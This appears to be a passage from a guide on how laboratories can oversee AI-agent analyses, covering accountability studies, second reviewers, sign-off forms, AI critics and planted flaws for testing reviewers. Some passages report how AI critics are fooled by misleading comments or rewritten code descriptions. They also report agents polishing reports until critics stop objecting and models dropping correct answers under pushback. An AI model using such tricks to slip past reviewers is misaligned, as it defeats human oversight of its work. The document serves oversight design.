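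A run of 20 approvals from this reviewer contains 1.3 flaws on average. Rechecking all 20 thoroughly, at two hours each, would take 40 hours and find about one flaw, assuming a recheck catches 80% of them. Rechecking a few approvals chosen at random throughout the year would take less time and would also cover reviewers who never have a long run. Reviewers can easily avoid an audit triggered by long runs of approvals by objecting to something trivial every few weeks. A reviewer whose objections come at regular intervals and concern details such as axis labels is probably doing this.

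Yu and colleagues propose showing reviewers their own approval rate over time, next to the defects found later. Without the defects, a rising approval rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has got worse. The September paper instead tested a program that used changes in a reviewer's comments to guess whether they came from the earlier or later half of that person's comments. The program scored 0.74 on a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while guessing "later" every time would have scored 0.71.

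## Making a named person answerable for the result

Requiring a named person to sign for each analysis takes almost no effort, which is probably why it is a common remedy. It is meant to make people check more carefully because their name is on the result. Experiments support this effect under some conditions, but a routine approval signature meets few of them.

### What the person answers for

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this remedy with students in a flight simulation. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their response times or for how well they tracked a moving target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer of the errors that the researchers attribute to automation bias. Accountability for response times or tracking did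 not reduce these errors, presumably because those students concentrated on speed or tracking instead. A reviewer who has to answer only for how long a review takes is in a similar position.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not accountable for their performance.

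The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly airline-style scenarios. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, whichever group they were in. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, so it may just mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check things. Scientists are more like the pilots than the students in this respect, since their reputations already depend on their results.

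### Knowing beforehand

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer and cares about how people reached it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

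*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that tested three predictions about how people cope with having to justify their views. People who know what the audience thinks, and haven't committed themselves, tend to move towards the audience's view. People who don't know what the audience thinks try to anticipate objections. People who have already committed themselves spend their effort defending what they said.

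All three could happen with the confounded drug experiment, in which the technician processed every treated sample on Monday. If the head of the laboratory has said how much she hopes the drug works, the reviewer knows which verdict will please her. A reviewer who is first asked to explain an approval a month after giving it will look for reasons why the batches don't matter. But a reviewer who knows from the start that someone will ask questions, and doesn't know who, has to think about what a sceptic would ask, such as when the samples were processed.

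The first problem can also affect professionals. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Signing at the end of a review need not be too late if the reviewer knows beforehand that they will have to give reasons for approving the analysis. A reviewer who has signed 200 approvals without being questioned has learned that no reasons are required. If the laboratory asks for reasons only after something goes wrong, the reviewer will mostly defend the approval.

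### Answering for the method or the result

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a judgement, while outcome accountability means answering for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities more accurately. One explanation is that people held accountable for outcomes are expected to be right without being told how, and the stress makes their thinking more rigid.

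Another reason for a laboratory to ask reviewers how they checked the analyses is that the number of missed flaws later discovered depends partly on luck. Suppose one reviewer reads the 200 analyses and misses 12 of the 20 flawed ones, while another signs everything unread and misses all 20. If a quarter of missed flaws come to light within a year, the first reviewer has to answer for 3 and the second for 5, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking each of them to explain how they checked a few analyses would show in ten minutes which one had read them.

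Process accountability would probably work less well in a working laboratory than it did in the experiments. Patil and colleagues point out that participants usually did not know which procedure the evaluator considered good, so they had to think for themselves. In an organisation with an official procedure, people may instead follow the steps without much thought and cite them when something goes wrong. Experimenters also tended to treat people under process accountability with more respect, for example by interviewing them about their reasoning, which could account for some of the benefit.

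Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which outcome accountability lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that required more holistic judgement. Checking exclusions resembles the analytical tasks, while deciding whether an exploratory result makes biological sense resembles the holistic ones. A laboratory can ask reviewers how they checked each analysis and also examine flaws that surface later, as long as it doesn't treat every missed flaw as negligence.

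The wording of the request may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". A reviewer who expects the first request is more likely to prepare a defence than to mention what they skipped.

### When a second reviewer adds little

In theory, having a second reviewer sign off helps a great deal. If two people each find 70% of faults and work independently, both will miss a fault only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they will find 91%.

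Skitka tested this with 144 students, who worked on the flight simulation in crews of one or two. In each pair, one student acted as pilot while the other helped watch for problems and did multiplication exercises, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its 6 wrong directives, and pairs did no better than individuals. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the 6.

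One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Skitka mentions an experiment in which members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors on a detection task as people working alone. The multiplication exercises may also have distracted the co-pilots.

People may share responsibility with the machine as well. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for errors of omission and roughly 0.6 for errors of commission. However, the students answered the question after the task and may have been explaining their own behaviour. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can erode accountability if they weaken users' sense of responsibility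 for a decision.

The experiment closest to a laboratory's situation had people inspect parts after a robot. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others saw boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with the defects it found marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed five in the last quarter. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2.

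The two groups spent similar amounts of time searching and uncovered similar shares of each image. They also reported similar effort and said they felt responsible for the task. The people working after the robot nonetheless seem to have looked less attentively. A laboratory therefore can't rely on review times or reviewers' sense of responsibility to judge whether their checks of an agent's work are effective.

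The difference may be due to complacency rather than shared responsibility, because the robot had been right on 240 images in a row. The second check was still worth having. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and people found about three more, for a total of about 98%. People working alone found about 80%.

A second person's effort can also depend on whether they see the first person's verdict. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated medical images for a letter. Second inspectors didn't reduce their effort when they couldn't see the first inspector's marks. When they could see marks from a reliable partner, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. They still didn't do significantly worse than people working alone, and pairs found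 about twice as many targets as individuals in the final part of the experiment (6.1 of 9 instead of 3.2).

Cymek also describes earlier experiments in which people checked chemical products while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors cut their checking substantially if they saw a reliable partner's verdicts, but not if they saw none. In another study, people who proofread a document after someone else spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if the first reader had been less reliable. A senior colleague who glances at a trusted postdoc's approval between meetings works under the conditions that encouraged the most loafing.

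A fully attentive second reviewer can also add little if both reviewers lack the same information. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's reviewer catches 8 of the 20 flawed analyses, and 6 of the 12 missed flaws were impossible to detect without a sample sheet that the reviewer never received. The table shows how many flaws the laboratory would catch with a second reviewer of equal ability.

| Second review | Flawed caught (of 20) |
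|---|---|
| None, or a signature without a check | 8 |
| Sees the first approval, lacks the sheet, finds flaws half as often | 10 |
| Works independently but also lacks the sheet | 11 |
| Works independently and has a 40% chance of finding any missed flaw | 13 |

Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of about 180 sound analyses, the laboratory will recheck about 18 of them instead of 9. A second review is more useful if the reviewer gets different material, such as the sample sheet instead of the report, and doesn't see the first verdict until both have finished. If the second reviewer almost never finds anything the first one missed, the laboratory is paying for a review that adds little.

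### What journals and conferences require

Publication rules place responsibility on human authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says AI tools can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors must disclose their use of AI and carefully review what it produces. They must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and should know which co-author is responsible for which part.

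The preprint server arXiv adopted a similar policy in 2023, under which everyone who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were generated. In August 2025, ICLR announced a policy for its 2026 conference that requires authors to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the content. Papers that violate the policy can be rejected without review.

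Organisers do sometimes enforce such rules. In 2026, the ACL organisers rejected papers over non-existent references. Such penalties may make authors check their references, but they give authors much less reason to check an analysis. Even an organiser who found the flaw in the confounded drug experiment might have trouble showing that the authors should have noticed it. If authors behave like the students who were held accountable for speed, they will put their effort into avoiding the errors that organisers can catch.

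Making every author responsible for everything also invites loafing. Skitka's pairs knew they were both responsible, and it didn't help. The ICMJE's requirement to know who is responsible for each part is more useful to a laboratory, because the laboratory then knows who should be able to explain the exclusions and who should be able to explain the batches.

### Taking the blame without the means to check

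A signature can also do harm. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

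The head of a busy laboratory could easily be in that position. Suppose she has one hour a week for AI-run analyses, and a thorough check takes two hours. She can check 26 analyses a year thoroughly, but she signs all 200. If the 20 flawed ones are spread evenly, 17 or 18 of them are among the 174 she signs without a thorough check. When one of those is discovered, everyone can see that she signed it, and nobody has to ask why the laboratory gave her 15 minutes for each analysis.

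The usual reply is that responsibility has to come with the means to exercise it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue that approval risks being ceremonial unless the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule or escalate a recommendation. They add that explanations and confidence scores don't solve the problem, because they haven't reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

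In a laboratory, that means time, access and the power to refuse. An hour a week is enough to run the 15-minute list of checks on all 200 analyses, which on the earlier figures would find half the flaws. The signatory also needs access to the raw data, the sample sheet and the trace, not just the report. The power to refuse is harder to establish on paper, because a signatory who receives an analysis the evening before a grant deadline can refuse it only in theory. A laboratory can check whether that power is real by looking at what happened the last time someone withheld a signature. If nobody ever has, despite a flaw rate of one in ten, either the reviewers aren't finding the flaws or they don't feel free to object.

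This reply doesn't fully answer Elish. A reviewer with time, access and authority can still miss a flaw that almost anyone would miss, and colleagues who learn of it afterwards will tend to find it obvious. A record of what the reviewer checked gives some protection, because others can then judge the review by what the reviewer could have known.

### A sign-off that records the checks

A bare approval might read "Reviewed and approved", followed by a name and a date. It would look the same whether the reviewer had spent two hours with the raw data or had read only the conclusion. The blood-pressure trial could have this sign-off instead:

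| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under review | The supplement lowers blood pressure at 12 weeks (209 patients, four clinics) |
| Reviewer's part in the work | Wrote a plan before opening the agent's analysis; did not instruct the agent |
| Checked, and how | Counted exclusions in the raw file: 18 with no final reading, 8 with changed medication, 5 who withdrew consent. Reran the corrected code on the raw data and got the same estimate. Confirmed six coefficients and 203 residual degrees of freedom. |
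| Problems found | Agent dropped 12 patients for a missing smoking status and treated clinic numbers as quantities; both corrected |
| Not checked | Whether the clinics calibrated their monitors in the same way. Whether the agent tried other models first, because the logs were missing. |
| Decision | Approved for the group meeting. Not approved for submission until someone has read the logs. |
| Time spent | 1 hour 50 minutes |
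| Name and date | Reviewer's signature |

The "not checked" row is the most useful one. It shows the next person where to look, and anyone who submits the paper without reading the logs now shares responsibility for that decision. The row also makes it easier for the reviewer to be honest, because they don't have to choose between vouching for everything and blocking the work. The separate decisions for the meeting and the paper serve the same purpose.

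No experiment has tested this form on scientists, but Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest how to use it. Reviewers should get the blank form before they open the analysis. The laboratory can then pick one sign-off in ten at random, and a colleague chosen afterwards can ask the reviewer to talk through it. At 15 minutes each, 20 conversations a year would take five hours of each side's time. In a group of six, everyone already knows what the others think, so a questioner from another laboratory may be better.

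The sign-off form should require as much writing for an approval as for a refusal. Otherwise the extra writing may discourage objections, as having to type in corrections did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

Reviewers will eventually fill in the form without thinking. They may copy last week's entries, or write "none" under "not checked" every time, which is hardly ever true. Specific numbers make copying easier to detect, since the count of excluded patients, for example, should differ between datasets. A colleague can also repeat one of the checks the reviewer claims to have done. If the reviewer says they reran the code and it doesn't run, the laboratory has found a problem with its reviews that signatures alone would not have revealed.

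## Using an AI critic without relying on it too much

An AI critic, usually a language model, can help the person who signs off on an analysis find its flaws. The critic first reads the report or the whole trace and lists what looks wrong, and a person then judges the list.

In the confounded drug experiment, an AI critic might comment that all 12 treated samples carry Monday's date and that 12 samples per group are too few for a t-test. The first comment is correct, and the problem it identifies ruins the analysis. The second is wrong, because a t-test works with 12 samples per group if the readings are roughly normal. Judging which comment is right is easier than finding the batch problem unaided, but the reviewer still has to open the sample sheet to check the dates.

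### Early experiments with people and critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. When someone had deliberately written a misleading summary, people who saw the criticisms found the intended flaw 50% more often.

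Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the model, and they took about as many from it as unaided people found in total. If unaided people found 10 flaws, assisted people would have reported about 15, roughly 10 from the model and 5 of their own. The 10 flaws from the model would therefore have raised the total by only about 5. People may have searched less, or the model may have listed some flaws before they got to them.

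*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared code reviews by people, an AI critic and teams of both. The critic, CriticGPT, was a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with extra training in criticising code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes.

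CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. In a related test on ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The assisted contractors reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than contractors working alone. They mostly kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often wrote new ones.

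The researchers pre-filled the contractors' review form with CriticGPT's comments, which may have made the job look like editing. If a laboratory does the same, its reviewers will probably remove false alarms rather than find problems the critic missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In the other 76%, they apparently didn't think the problem mattered much. Second contractors who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, and a confident critique can persuade people that a sound answer is bad.

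### Eight reviewers and an audit agent

The code in those tests was short, and the models are now old. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that is closer to the problem laboratories face. DiscoveryAgent is a system of AI agents that investigates a scientific question over many rounds and saves every step. Scientists can question a separate audit agent, which searches those records, traces claims to their evidence and reruns analyses.

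The researchers generated a paper from one of the system's projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins. They altered it so that it misrepresented results in the code or logs. Eight people then had up to an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved records and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
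| Errors reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large even for eight people, but some of it may come from the records rather than the agent. The other 19 reports from the audit group weren't necessarily false alarms, since an AI-written paper probably has errors that nobody planted. The researchers were also testing their own system.

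In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it, and the agent withdrew the claim. Arguing with a critic in this way is useful, but the withdrawal proves little, and the figure was better evidence that the claim was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews research which found that language models often abandon correct answers when someone challenges them, even with invalid arguments.

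### The errors that 607 reviewers mostly missed

Some of the highest published hit rates for AI critics come from papers on clinical trials. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues reported on 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* who had judged papers without knowing that they contained planted errors. The three papers used had nine major and five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found, on average, between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors.

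In October 2026, a group led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California posted a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The group gave the same papers to 15 language models. GeekWeek reports that the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. The worst model found more than half. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per paper.

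The models' training data might have covered the old papers, so the researchers also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. Without internet access, the best hit rate on these trials was 99%.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, and someone who found a good reason to reject a paper may have stopped there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point to *Science*, noting that a language model won't stop looking. Some of today's standards for trials were also less common in 2008.

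A hit rate of 96% also doesn't measure false alarms. GeekWeek reports that the models found fault with the unaltered papers in 14–29% of cases. At those rates, a critic would catch 19 of the hypothetical laboratory's 20 flawed analyses each year, but would also wrongly flag between 25 and 52 of its 180 sound ones. However, some of the complaints about unaltered papers may have been justified. The most common was that a paper's results didn't adequately support its conclusions, a problem that is not rare in medicine.

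*Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed list of the errors. Anthropic developed both judges and the winning model, but the fixed list leaves less room for favouritism than a general judgement of quality would.

General judgements seem to depend on the judge. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with AI reviews of the same papers. An AI judge preferred the AI review every time, while former journal editors, who saw only ten of the pairs, preferred it 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. A laboratory therefore shouldn't let another model decide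 whether the critic's comments are right.

AI critics have improved so quickly that older tests are a poor guide to current models. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (November 2025) concluded that the models it tested couldn't reliably detect methodological flaws in trials or missing information in trial reports. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured the share of errors that AI checkers found in public policy papers. The highest share rose from about 30% to 99% in roughly 18 months. The 99% comes from papers with a single error, and the researchers measured the accuracy of a different model's flags.

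These results probably overstate what a critic will catch in a laboratory. Trials follow strict conventions, so departures from them stand out, and a planted error usually leaves some sign in the paper. The report on the drug experiment would contain no such sign unless the agent happened to mention the processing dates.

### What the critic gets to read

In another test, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project and altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results. They scored an auditor by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the auditor finds most of the altered claims and is usually right when it flags one. The auditor scored 0.965 when it had the project's records and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have earned a score of 0.67, so the auditor almost certainly missed most of the altered claims when it lacked the records.

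Auditors sometimes missed problems even when they had the records. Another AI system had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, which makes the model look better than it is, and a warning about this had been deleted from the report. This system's records were less organised, and all three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

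Telling the critic what rule the work has to obey also helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs in published software. A model reviewing the code found 11 when it had to infer the rules from the code, and 20 when the researchers stated the rule each bug broke. Newer models could recall many of the older bugs from training, but the same model did both reviews, so memory is unlikely to explain the difference.

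A laboratory won't know in advance which rule an analysis breaks, so it can't expect that much improvement. It can still give the critic the protocol, the sample sheet and the reviewer's own plan, and state the usual rules for the experiment, such as "every batch must contain treated and untreated samples". It should also give the critic an open-ended request. In a preliminary test by Liu and Gao, a model judged 10 of 30 pairs of functions correctly without a checklist but only 5 or 6 with one. The model did worse with the checklist because it tended to declare the code safe after working through the list.

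### Critics that believe what they read

AI critics can show automation bias too. Liu and Gao gave language models pieces of code, some with security flaws, along with notes from a code analysis program, some of which were false. When a note wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, the share of real flaws that the models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. The opposite error, listing a check as missing when the code had one, never reduced accuracy significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

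An AI agent's report is full of similar assurances. If the agent in the drug experiment writes that it "adjusted for batch effects", a critic may accept this without looking at the model the agent fitted, even if nobody intended to deceive it.

Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they checked each note in a separate request and then showed the model which notes were false. This raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for one model, but the gain for another was half as large and not statistically significant. For the drug experiment, the laboratory could give a critic only the code and the sample sheet and ask whether the analysis can separate the drug's effect from the batch's.

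Some people deliberately try to fool AI critics. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that tricks can raise the scores that AI reviewers give to research. In software, according to Liu and Gao, one group hid 32 of 33 real security flaws from AI review systems by rewriting the descriptions that accompanied the code. They also mention a test on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the danger seems to vary. Sabotage is less of a risk for a laboratory than for a journal, but an agent that revises its report until the critic stops objecting may only make the report sound better. The critic should therefore recheck the data and code after each revision.

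### How much the person adds

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's reviewer catches 40% of flawed analyses and a critic catches 80%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, or an average of 2.4 of the 20 flawed analyses. If the reviewer stops looking for flaws and only approves the critic's list, an average of 4 will go undetected.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every correct flag. That may be hard, because a critic that also flags 10% of the 180 sound analyses produces 18 false alarms and 16 correct flags, so only 47% of its flags are right. A reviewer who has just dismissed several flags in a row may well dismiss the next one. The table shows what happens if the reviewer rejects a quarter of the correct flags for flaws they haven't already found.

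| Arrangement | Flawed caught (of 20) | Flawed missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 8 | 12 |
| Critic's flags only, all correct ones accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Reviewer also reads every analysis | 17.6 | 2.4 |
| Critic's flags only, a quarter of correct ones rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Reviewer also reads every analysis, but rejects a quarter of the correct flags on flaws they missed | 15.2 | 4.8 |

If the reviewer accepts every correct flag, reading all 200 analyses catches only 1.6 additional flawed ones a year. At half an hour per analysis, each additional catch takes about 62 hours of reading. The gain doubles to 3.2 a year if the reviewer tends to reject correct flags, because a reviewer who has already found a flaw doesn't need the critic to persuade them.

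It is also a guess that the reviewer and the critic catch flaws independently. If both tend to notice the same obvious slips, all 8 of the reviewer's catches may be among the critic's 16, in which case the reviewer's reading adds nothing. If the reviewer's 8 include the 4 that the critic misses, together they catch all 20. The reviewer therefore helps most by looking for flaws that the critic is unlikely to find, such as those that can be spotted only by someone who knows how the technician ran the assay.

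Counting flagged analyses also understates the work of judging a critic's output. CriticGPT made about four comments per answer in its usual setting. At that rate, a critic would make 800 comments on the laboratory's 200 analyses, and all four comments on a seriously flawed analysis might be about something else. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The laboratory can ask for the most serious comments first, each with the line it refers to and a quick way to test it. For example, a scientist could spend an afternoon on "consider possible batch effects" but can count the samples by treatment and date in a minute.

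Reviewers shouldn't accept an AI's comment just because it sounds expert. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) asked several AI products to review the methods in the same excerpts and got different verdicts. They recommend evaluating the concern rather than assuming a flaw exists. Still, many of the comments are useful. In a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to a machine-learning conference, 35% said a Google tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*.

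### When the critic finds nothing

Scientists may treat an empty list from an AI critic as approval. If they approve a flawed analysis because the critic didn't flag it, they make an error of omission, like the students in Skitka's experiment who missed events that their flight computer didn't report.

An empty list carries some information. In the example, the critic leaves 166 analyses unflagged, and 4 of them (2.4%) are flawed. That rate is well below the original 10% and also below the 5% at which a check became worthwhile in the earlier example. On those figures, a reviewer who skips the unflagged analyses isn't being complacent.

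But the calculation holds only if the critic catches 80% of the laboratory's own flaws. It may catch fewer if it is the same model as the agent that ran the analysis, because both may lack the same knowledge. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write summaries and criticise them, and expected it to recognise as a critic any mistake it could recognise as a writer. By the same reasoning, a critic that has never learned that reagent kits differ won't flag an analysis that ignores the differences.

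Suppose 10 of the 20 flaws are slips, of which the critic catches 80%, and 10 come from information the model lacks, of which it catches 10%. The critic then catches 9 flaws instead of 16. Of the 173 unflagged analyses, 11 are flawed, or 6.4%, so checking them is worthwhile after all. If the reviewer reads everything and catches 40% of each kind of flaw, 6.6 flawed analyses go undetected, compared with 2.4 in the original calculation.

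A critic from another developer may miss different things, and disagreements between two critics can show a reviewer where to look. Agreement is less reassuring, because two models that learned from much of the same text may overlook the same problems. Science News reports that AI reviewers don't produce diverse feedback, and King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could push research towards conventional arguments. Giving a critic different information probably helps more than using a different model, since no critic can find the confounded dates without the sample sheet.

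A critic can also fail to mention a flaw that it could detect. Saunders and colleagues separately measured how well models could tell whether an answer was flawed and how well they could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew. A laboratory could therefore ask the critic for both a list of flaws and the probability that the analysis contains a serious one. If the critic listed no flaws but estimated a 40% probability, the laboratory would have reason to look again. The critic should also state what it did not examine, so that nobody assumes it checked a file it never opened.

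### Reading the analysis or the critique first

Reading the critique before the analysis is quicker and shows a reviewer where to start. For someone who can't read the agent's code, it may be the only way to review the analysis. But reviewers may then rely on the critique's list of problems instead of looking for others themselves. The contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments seldom added their own, although McAleese and colleagues did not test whether they would have found more by reading the code first.

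The best evidence for reading the analysis before the critique comes from studies of other kinds of aid. In Cymek's study, second inspectors put in less effort only when they could see a reliable partner's marks. This suggests hiding the critique until the reviewer has finished. But reviewers may still abandon their first answer after seeing the AI's, as in the cognitive forcing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A reviewer who has noticed something odd about the dates might drop the point if the critic didn't mention it, so the laboratory should keep the reviewer's original notes.

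Reading every analysis in full before opening the critique would take too long for most laboratories. The 15-minute list of checks described earlier, which finds half the flaws, is a reasonable compromise. The comparison of options below assumes that the reviewer spends another half an hour on each of the 34 analyses the critic flags, that the reviewer and the critic miss flaws independently, and that the reviewer recognises every correct flag.

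| Policy | Hours a year | Flawed caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the critic's flags only | 17 | 16 |
| Short list for every analysis, then the critic's flags | 67 | 18 |

Reviewers catch two more flawed analyses in the additional 50 hours, so the list is worthwhile if a missed flaw wastes more than 25 hours. It becomes more worthwhile if the laboratory replaces the checks that the critic already does well with ones that depend on information the critic never receives, such as asking the technician whether anything unusual happened that week. If that raised the additional catches from two to three, each would take about 17 hours.

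Reviewers who know that a critique is coming may rush their own notes, much as people put less effort into a shared task. If the notes they make before opening the critique get shorter every month while their final reviews stay the same length, they are relying more on the critic.

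## Measuring whether the review catches errors

Shorter notes are a warning sign, but they don't show how many flaws get through, and neither do the easiest figures to collect, such as the approval rate. The hypothetical laboratory's reviewer approves 91.5% of analyses, but two very different reviewers could both have that rate.

| Reviewer | Flawed flagged (of 20) | Sound flagged (of 180) | Approved |
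|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only to flawed analyses | 17 | 0 | 91.5% |
| As described | 8 | 9 | 91.5% |
| Picks 17 analyses at random | 2 | 15 | 91.5% |

Review time is no better as a measure. In the circuit-board experiment, people working after a robot spent about as long searching as people working alone but found fewer defects. Confidence is also a poor guide, since it barely changed when the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues began to fix more silent defects.

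*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording each defect found in AI-generated work and whether it was found during the review or later. Such a log is worth keeping because every defect found later is one the review missed. However, it overstates the share of defects the review catches, because it leaves out those nobody has found.

To calculate a hit rate, the laboratory has to know how many flaws there were to find, which it can do by planting some. Researchers did this with the *BMJ*'s reviewers in 2008, and some industries do it routinely. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that US airports show screeners fictitious weapons, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratories.

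Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report what share of deliberately planted errors gets past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. They know of tests that used planted failures to see what the monitors missed, but no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

### Planting a flaw and taking it out again

The procedure needs a colleague who isn't reviewing the analyses.

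1. The colleague lists flaws that the agent has really made, including any that surfaced after approval, and chooses from the list.
2. The colleague plants one flaw in a copy of an analysis that someone has already checked thoroughly, then reruns the code so that the figures, logs and report match the altered version.
3. A log records what changed, in which file, and what a reviewer would have to say to have caught it. Neither the reviewer nor the agent can open the log.
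4. The reviewer gets the altered copy among the week's ordinary work. The colleague counts a hit only if the reviewer identifies the planted flaw, since a complaint about the axis labels doesn't show that the reviewer saw it.
5. Once the reviewer has given a verdict, the colleague reveals the flaw and deletes the copy. No result leaves the laboratory until a second person has confirmed that the log shows no open plants.

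If the colleague uses a new analysis instead of an old one, the reviewer also needs to review the original afterwards, or it will never have been properly reviewed.

Choosing which errors to plant is the hardest step. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic to show differences between the systems. Litvak then made the errors harder to catch by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the harder errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were deletions.

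A laboratory should therefore plant some omissions too, such as a report that no longer mentions 12 excluded patients. It also has to check that each planted flaw is a real one, because a reviewer who sensibly ignores a harmless change will be counted as having missed an error. Litvak checked only some of the 100 by hand and admits some unease about the rest.

Some flaws are easy to plant. For example, the colleague can turn a sound experiment into the confounded drug experiment by editing a copy of the sample sheet so that every treated sample is dated Monday and every untreated sample is dated Thursday. If the analysis never used the dates, the code and figures can stay the same.

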